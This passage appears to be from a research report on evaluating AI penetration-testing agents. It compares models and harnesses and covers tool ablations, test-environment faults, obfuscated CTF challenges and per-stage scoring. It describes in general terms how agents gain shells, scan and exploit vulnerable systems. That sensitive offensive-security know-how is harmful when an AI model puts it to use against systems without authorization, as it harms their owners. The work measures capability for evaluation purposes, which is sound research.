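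Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had no equivalent of Incalmo's stable connections. In the run that Anthropic describes, it sent its later commands through the original flaw in the web server. Singer and colleagues had seen Claude Sonnet 4 do the same and considered it fragile, because each extra machine in the chain adds another point where a command can fail. This fragility may be one reason the newer model succeeded in only some attempts.

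Anthropic infers that the older model already had the strategic reasoning it needed, since it succeeded once the toolkit handled the details. The evidence is mixed. Incalmo also handles some of the strategy by finding suitable weaknesses and suggesting routes, but models without direct access to the route service still succeeded on some networks.

### Claude Code and an external planner

General-purpose coding agents have also overtaken many purpose-built security agents. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025; not the CyberGym team) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 120 vulnerable applications, giving it a standard Kali Linux machine and a short task description. Claude Code did better than PentestGPT, PentestAgent and two other security agents at almost every stage. It frequently gained a working command line on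 the target, whereas PentestAgent often obtained an attack but never got one to work.

This comparison doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the difference in results, because each security agent ran on the strongest model it supported rather than on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To separate the two, the researchers changed one at a time, first running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a different harness, OpenInterpreter, and then running Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025). Neither combination pinpointed the exploitable weakness on any target.

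The complete failure in both cases is surprising, and it may reflect how the agents were controlled more than what they knew about security. The agents sometimes stopped to wait for a person to choose the next step, and the test rules forbade any real guidance. Still, the results are a striking example of an interaction between model and harness, since neither the strong model nor the strong harness achieved much without the other.

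Claude Code also had weaknesses. It often abandoned a promising attack halfway through and started something else. It scanned inconsistently, checking every port on one target, the 1,000 most common on another and its own selection on a third. Whether it found a forgotten administration page on a high port, like the one in the first section, would depend on which scan it chose. It also tended to write its own scripts for testing websites, although existing tools offer thousands of ready-made checks that are faster and cover more. The researchers suspect that such tools appear too rarely in the model's training data.

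CheckMate moves long-term planning from the model to a separate planner. It stores a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the facts it may produce. If a scan finds a particular web application, for example, every stored check for that application becomes available. The planner works out which actions are possible, the model picks one, and an agent carries it out. A model or a set of fixed rules then turns the output into new facts. CheckMate stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of possible actions.

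CheckMate gained a working command line in 88 per cent of its tests, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved on Claude Code's success rate by over 20 per cent. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, CheckMate averaged 7.75 minutes and $0.68, less than half the time and money Claude Code needed. CheckMate was also more consistent. Claude Code failed to repeat its success across three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks.

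CheckMate also supplies ready-made commands for specialised tools, so these gains aren't due to planning alone. But they show that a tool can be worth having even when the model could do without it. Claude Code succeeded unaided on the 20 shared targets, and the extra software still halved the cost.

### Which tools a stronger model can replace

The tools most likely to become unnecessary are those that make up for a model's poor instruction-following, limited memory or lack of knowledge. Deng and colleagues give three examples from older agents: summaries that compensate for a short context window, separate roles for models that can't follow a long list of instructions, and manuals for models that don't know a tool's options. VulnBot's shrinking lead over PentestGPT is consistent with newer models needing less of this help.

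A model can't replace tools that give it access to a system. A scanner reports which services respond, and a debugger shows what is in a program's memory at a particular moment. That information isn't in any training data. The monitoring test described earlier is the clearest case, because no agent could intercept network traffic without a tool to see it.

The same is true of heavy computation. Testing millions of possible passwords takes a program and a processor. A strong model may be able to write its own password cracker instead of using a ready-made one, but it still needs a machine to run it on. A shell on Kali Linux is therefore a generous baseline, because it already provides access, computing power and a large collection of tools.

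Stronger models can also work around some faulty tools if the output shows that the tool failed, but a silent failure gives them no such signal. In a simulation from summer 2025, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 an unreliable tool for getting past a Windows security feature. Anthropic reports that in one run the model detected the failure from the tool's output and used another known method.

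All of these comparisons between toolkits and plain shells use models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. The scores mentioned earlier for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) don't show whether better tools would help it, because testing that requires running the same model with different tools. Repeating the Equifax test with such a recent model would also partly test its memory, because the flaw is now nine years old and detailed accounts of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Incalmo got through that network are public.

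## How can an evaluation tell weak reasoning from weak tooling?

Evaluators can tell weak reasoning from weak tooling by changing one while keeping the other fixed, and repeating the runs often enough to rule out luck. Few published evaluations do both. Researchers have run one model in several harnesses, taken tools away, rewritten tasks to demand more skill with tools, and scored each stage of a test separately. Each design tests something narrower than whether the model or the tools caused a failure, and a fault in the test environment can spoil the results of any of them.

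### One model in several harnesses

*Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration* (Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo, 2026) studied HexStrike-AI, open-source software that gives a model access to more than 150 security tools through MCP. Three pairings of model and harness attempted 86 challenges from picoCTF, an educational hacking competition, under each of three rules about which tools they could use, for a total of 774 trials. DeepSeek did 2.1 times as well in one harness as in another.

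The model was the same, so that gap came from the harness and not from the model's knowledge, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the harness mattered. It also doesn't show that the better harness would help other models as much, because the study tested only three of the four pairings of two models and two harnesses. The earlier comparison of PentestGPT and VulnBot gives reason for caution, because the better agent's lead fell from 12 points to 3 with a newer model. Gerard and colleagues call the wider claim a hypothesis.

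Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran a similar comparison and repeated it. They put GPT-5 in three general-purpose coding harnesses and had each attempt all 104 XBOW tasks twice:

| Harness | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |

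Codex, OpenCode and Pi all ran on Kali Linux with the same security programs and a limit of $0.75 per task. Codex's lead therefore came from the harness itself, meaning its prompts, how it handles the history, or when it gives up. Dhakal and colleagues found that OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring earlier on many failed attempts and cost less than half as much as Codex. Codex's persistence is hard to classify as either reasoning or tooling. Codex is also OpenAI's own harness, so it may work better with GPT-5 than with another company's model.

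The score from a single pass can depend a lot on luck. Pi solved 12 fewer tasks in the second pass than in the first, with nothing changed. That drop is as large as Codex's lead over Pi in the first pass.

### Choosing the baseline

A specialised agent's apparent contribution depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the earlier ablation with GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2's three added components raised its XBOW score from 54 to 85 per cent. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2 and no security-specific additions, and it averaged 79.8 per cent over two passes. PentestGPT v2's lead over Codex is therefore about 5 points, compared with the 31-point gain in the ablation.

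The 31 points therefore measure the gain over a weak starting point, and most of that gain was available from ordinary software. The three components may still have been useful, since a general coding harness may already contain its own versions of some of them.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Dhakal and colleagues took PentestGPT v2's score from the published paper instead of running the system themselves. About 40 of the 104 targets needed repairs, so the two teams did not test exactly the same benchmark. Codex also spent an average of $0.49 per task, while PentestGPT v2's reported median was $0.18. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but Codex probably had a larger budget.

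MAPTA, a security agent that divides its work among three roles, kept a larger lead over Codex. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 76.9 per cent of XBOW, while Codex averaged 67.3 per cent with the same model. MAPTA's whole run cost $21.38, compared with $27.71 for Codex.

Evaluations need to control for prompts in the same way. Dhakal and colleagues added security advice to Codex's prompt in two ways. Codex solved 64 and 58 tasks in two passes with one version and 60 and 68 with the other, compared with 70 both times with the standard prompt. The results vary too much between passes to prove that the advice did harm, but they give no sign that it helped.

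### Several models in one harness

The reverse design keeps the harness fixed and changes the model. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a study of agents that work out what compiled programs do, every model had the same harness, prompt structure and 61 tools. Differences in performance therefore reflect the models, or at least how well each works with that harness.

Dhakal and colleagues used this design too. In Codex, the average score rose from 67.3 per cent with GPT-5 to 79.8 with GPT-5.2 and 92.3 with GPT-5.5. The spending limit rose at the same time, from $0.75 to $5 per task, which could have explained part of the improvement. To check, they counted only the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved for $0.75 or less and found 89, more than the 81 that GPT-5 solved in two passes combined.

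Varying only the model can't show how much the harness matters. According to the published account, a 2026 benchmark by the company Ridge Security compared models inside a single harness, so it can't support its conclusion that the harness matters more than the model. If five models all score between 70 and 75 per cent in one harness, the harness may be lifting them all to about the same level, or the models may be equally good and would score in that range in any harness. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the models in a second harness.

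To measure the effects of both the model and the harness, an evaluation must test at least two models in two harnesses. NCC Group did this in its research on automated penetration testing, using two small Qwen models and two agent designs, one with a single model and the other with several cooperating parts. The researchers wrote the challenges so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training.

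### Did the repairs to HexStrike-AI work?

After the first 774 trials, Gerard and colleagues diagnosed the failures, corrected existing tools, changed how the agent behaved and added eleven tools. They then re-ran the failed trials, and the overall solve rate rose from 55.4 to 72.0 per cent.

Part of that rise would have happened without any repairs, because the agents retried only the trials they had failed and kept their earlier successes. The rates correspond to 429 solved trials at first and 557 afterwards. The agents solved 128 of the 345 failed trials (37 per cent) on the second try. These figures don't show how many they would have solved on a second try with the old software.

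Such lucky re-runs occurred in the two passes by Dhakal and colleagues. Codex failed 34 tasks in its first pass and solved 11 of them (32 per cent) in the second. OpenCode solved 10 of its 47 first-pass failures (21 per cent), and Pi solved 7 of 46 (15 per cent).

Gerard and colleagues' own stability check suggests a lower rate. They made 60 further runs, apparently three for each of 20 trials, and 17 of the 20 had the same outcome every time. If three trials in 20 have mixed results, two runs of the same trial should disagree about 10 per cent of the time. Half of those disagreements should be a failure followed by a success, which is 5 per cent of all trials, or about 11 per cent of the 345 failures. With only three mixed results, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 per cent.

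| Assumed rate of lucky re-runs | Extra solves from luck | Solve rate with no repairs | Extra solves left for the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (stability check) | 38 | 60.3% | 90 |
| 15% (Pi) | 52 | 62.1% | 76 |
| 21% (OpenCode) | 72 | 64.7% | 56 |
| 32% (Codex) | 110 | 69.6% | 18 |

The repairs probably helped, since luck could explain the whole gain only at a rate of 37 per cent. But they may have contributed only about 2 to 12 of the reported 16.6 percentage points. The rates for Codex, OpenCode and Pi come from a different benchmark and model, so they are only a rough guide.

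The reported significance test can't distinguish a real improvement from luck. Gerard and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many trials changed from failure to success with how many changed from success to failure. They reran only the failures, so no trial could change from success to failure. Under those conditions, eleven gains are enough for a p-value below 0.001. Each pairing of model and harness had about 115 failures on average. If 11 per cent of those succeeded by luck when rerun, the result would be about 13 gains and a statistically significant improvement, even if nothing had been changed between runs.

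For the same reason, the study can't show whether a corrected tool made the agent fail a challenge it had previously solved. The earlier success would still count.

A fair control would run all 774 trials again with both the old and the new software. A smaller one would repeat only the 345 failures with each version and subtract the old version's gains from the new version's, but it would miss any earlier successes that the new software turns into failures. Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the repairs on the same challenges they used to measure them, so evaluators should also set some challenges aside until the repairs are finished.

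Even a fair re-run would combine the effects of correcting a tool, adding a tool and changing the agent's behaviour. Each may have produced some of the gain, and only separate runs can show how much. Gerard and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures come from reasoning or the environment, not from missing tools. This conclusion groups reasoning failures with environment failures, though the two need very different remedies.

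### Taking a tool away

Removing a tool shows what it contributes only if the agent can't get the same thing another way. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission. The UK AI Security Institute led the cybersecurity part, which used two openly released models that the report calls Model E and Model F. Both attempted the 40 professional-level challenges in the Cybench benchmark and 79 InterCode-CTF tasks, ten times each.

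The agents normally had one tool for Bash commands and another for Python scripts. The researchers removed one tool at a time but left Bash and Python installed on the machine. They also left the prompt unchanged, so it still described the missing tool as available.

When the agents lost either the Python tool or the Bash tools, their success fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Both programs were still available, so agents without the Python tool started Python from Bash, and agents without the Bash tools ran Bash commands from a Python script. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests should uninstall Python completely or stop Python scripts from running Bash commands.

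When the Python tool was removed on InterCode-CTF, the models' workarounds increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Judging by success rate alone, the tool would seem hardly to matter. Under a tighter token limit, removing it might have looked like a serious loss of ability.

Weak reasoning can also be mistaken for a token limit that is too low. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it solved almost nothing more when the researchers doubled the limit. It had been repeating itself, and in 55 per cent of its runs the reasoning at some point was nearly identical from one step to the next. Raising a limit is therefore a better test of whether it caused a failure than counting how many runs reached it.

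### Faults in the test environment

Some failures come from faults in the task or its environment, not from the agent. Both models failed task 7 of InterCode-CTF in all ten attempts. Seah and colleagues found in the logs that the agent could not reach the website to download a file, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In task 79, the instructions referred to a file as `encrypt.txt` when its name was `encrypt.py`, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

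To estimate how common virtual machine faults were, the researchers searched the InterCode-CTF logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a fault in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. These figures don't measure how many failures the faults caused, because an agent's own slow script can also time out and an agent can recover from a fault. Both models attempted the same tasks on the same kind of machine, so the models' own behaviour must explain part of the threefold difference.

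An automated scan of the logs flagged failed internet access in almost every task that the models solved less than half the time, and in very few of the others. The missing connection may have made those tasks hard, or agents may look for help online mainly when they are stuck. Repeating the tasks with a working connection would show which explanation is right.

The standard precaution is to solve every task before testing the agent, as an experienced penetration tester did for Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. This shows that a solution exists, but the tester may have used a different machine with different tools. Running a known solution in the agent's own container and through its harness is more informative. If the known solution fails there, the agent's failure is weak evidence about its reasoning.

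Many benchmarks don't supply the official solutions this check needs. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined CVE-Bench, a set of 40 challenges based on real weaknesses, and found an official solution for only one. In a trial of one case, the official solution ran but did not pass the benchmark's own test. An agent that wrote the same attack in that trial would have scored zero, whether the fault lay in the solution, the test or the researchers' setup.

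A fault that affects many tasks at once is easier to notice. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), a network configuration mistake caused 25 immediate failures. The researchers then decided to count a run of their 40-challenge benchmark only if at least 35 challenges complete. This rule excludes runs with a large breakdown but accepts runs in which up to five challenges don't complete. In their main harness, two challenges never start. Scoring five broken challenges as failures could lower the result by up to 12.5 percentage points.

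### Making the tools harder to use

An evaluator can change the task rather than the agent, so that the reasoning stays the same but the work with tools gets harder. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a program that rewrites the Python code in a challenge without changing what the code does. Evolve-CTF runs the known solution on each new version to confirm that the same attack still works.

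One evaluation used 16 challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with 23 new versions of each. Thirteen model configurations attempted every version five times, with access to Bash and Python and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run.

| Change to the code | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Conditions that never apply | 95.1% |
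| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| Scrambled and compressed by an obfuscator | 28.4% |

The researchers chose challenges that good models could already solve, so the starting score is high by design. This makes the later drop easier to interpret, since the models could work out the attack when the code was readable.

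The agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges and 8,776 on the versions with all four kinds of added code. Most of the increase came from searching the files and printing selected lines. The versions with all four kinds are kept to about the same length as those with a single change, so length alone doesn't explain the fall to 64 per cent.

The 28.4 per cent solve rate for obfuscated code overstates how well the models handle obfuscation. In three of the 16 challenges, the agent only has to run the program it receives, and nearly every model did so whatever the code looked like. If the models always solved those three, their rate on the other 13 was about 12 per cent.

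In 97.9 per cent of failures the agent ran out of tokens, and in 1.1 per cent it submitted too many wrong answers. Honarvar and colleagues infer that the rewritten code doesn't usually cause logical errors but makes models need more tokens than the limit allows. In one example consistent with this, an agent correctly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it, but the script had a syntax error. The agent then tried several worse ideas and had used most of its tokens by the time it produced a working script.

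The inference is still uncertain. Model E in the joint testing exercise also ran out of tokens, and a higher token limit didn't help it. Honarvar and colleagues did not repeat their test with a higher limit. Evolve-CTF also can't fully separate skill with tools from the ability to read code, because finding six useful lines among hundreds of useless ones takes both.

Four of the models had a setting for extra reasoning, which helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and made almost no difference to Kimi K2. This is some evidence that something other than the amount of reasoning limited the models' performance.

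Rewriting a task can also make memorised answers less useful. An agent that remembers a challenge's answer can succeed without good reasoning or good tools, so an experiment that changes either one will seem to show that it doesn't matter. He and colleagues cite a comparison with live competitions in which removing 71 cases of memorisation lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points. Dhakal and colleagues placed a new random flag in every target, which prevents agents from succeeding with a remembered flag but not with a remembered method.

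### Scoring each stage

When an agent fails a long test, scores for each stage can show where the failure began. NCC Group uses a simple version of this, recording whether a run failed to read the challenge, failed to solve it, failed to use a tool correctly, produced a solution with a code error, or succeeded. This classification shows where a run failed but not why, since either the model or the software may have caused a failed tool call.

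*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scores the stages in much more detail. Experts built 12 vulnerable web scenarios and wrote reference answers for 346 tasks. A fixed set of ordinary programs does the reconnaissance, so every model starts with the same facts. The model then has to list possible weaknesses, discard those that don't apply, decide which to try next, write an attack, and repair attacks that won't run. At each stage, it receives the experts' answer to the previous stage, a form of the ground-truth injection described earlier.

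Nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, did poorly at most stages. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts, they averaged 0.29 for listing weaknesses, 0.55 for discarding them and 0.25 for deciding what to try next. A simple rule that ranks weaknesses by their published severity did almost as well on the last stage, scoring 0.245. Since no tool was involved, the models' low scores point to weak reasoning.

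A problem with how information is presented can look like a reasoning problem. About half the errors in discarding weaknesses involved version numbers. Some models decided that version 5.0.20 was outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written with "less than or equal to" signs, but got it right when the range was written in words. A harness could convert the signs to words automatically.

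PentestEval measures separately whether attack code runs and whether it works. On average, 74 per cent of the Python scripts ran without syntax errors, but only 20 per cent achieved their purpose. The results for command-line attacks are less reliable. For Qwen-Max, the paper reports that 1 per cent of commands ran and 95 per cent succeeded, even though a command has to run to succeed.

In about a third of the failed attacks, the model had changed or dropped special characters that the attack needed, apparently because it treated them as errors. If a shell had altered the characters on the way, the result would look much the same at the target. An evaluator can tell these causes apart only by comparing the model's output with what the target received, as the witness method does.

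Yang and colleagues also ran the stages in sequence with GPT-4o, three times per scenario, and then supplied correct answers at successive points:

| Correct answer supplied | Successful runs (of 36) |
|---|---|
| None | 11 (31%) |
| List of possible weaknesses | 18 (50%) |
| List after discarding those that don't apply | 19 (53%) |
| Decision about what to try | 24 (67%) |

This breakdown of the 25 failures is more useful than the stage scores. Seven runs succeeded when the agent had the right list of weaknesses, and another five succeeded when it had the right decisions. Twelve runs still failed, so the trouble must have been in writing, repairing or running the attack. The counts are small and come from 12 scenarios, so a difference of one run, as between the second and third rows, means nothing.

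Multiplying an agent's stage scores doesn't predict how often it succeeds. GPT-4o's scores for the first four stages multiply to about 2 per cent, but it succeeded in 31 per cent of runs. The scores measure agreement with experts, and an agent can disagree with the experts about most weaknesses and still find one it can exploit.

One comparison in the study comes close to testing execution alone. PentestGPT succeeded in 39 per cent of runs when security experts carried out its suggestions and in 31 per cent when another agent did. The difference is three runs in 36, which could easily be chance. The experts may also have corrected mistakes in the suggestions, so even a larger gap would not have isolated the effect of execution.

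PentestEval does not measure how well an agent uses tools for reconnaissance, because fixed programs do that part. A model that tends to scan too few ports, or misreads a long scan result, would not lose points for it.

### What a report should state

Most published evaluations leave out the information needed to find the cause of a failure. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveyed 100 papers. Nearly all the agents used tools, but only one paper reported how accurately they called them, while 51 reported how often the agents succeeded.

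Dhakal and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers. Together with the problems described above, it suggests that a report should include:

- the exact model, its settings and the date of the runs
- the harness and its version, the prompts, and every tool the agent could use, including programs it could reach indirectly
- the limits on money, tokens, time and steps, and how many failures ended at each limit
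- the version of the benchmark, any tasks the researchers repaired or left out, and whether a known solution works in the agent's own environment
- the result for the same model in a good general-purpose harness
- the number of repeated runs, with the mean and the spread as well as the best score
- the raw logs.

Repeated runs matter because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In the joint testing exercise, this happened on 45 of the 79 InterCode-CTF tasks for Model F and 39 for Model E. The uncertainty in the success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so for these tasks five attempts would have been nearly as good as ten.

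The way an evaluation summarises repeated runs can change a score more than a new tool does. In the same two passes with GPT-5, Codex scores 57 per cent if a task must succeed both times, 67 per cent on average, and 78 per cent if one success is enough. In another comparison, PentestGPT v2 leads Codex by 5 points, but this sets its best score in three trials against Codex's average. Using PentestGPT v2's own average of 83 per cent reduces the lead to about 3 points.

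Logs are most useful if they contain the model's call, the text that reached the tool, the tool's full output and the part of it the model saw. In one run that ProjectDiscovery examined, the agent worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because an ampersand in a web form was not encoded. A reader with both the model's call and the request that reached the server could tell whether the model had left the ampersand unencoded or the harness had altered it.
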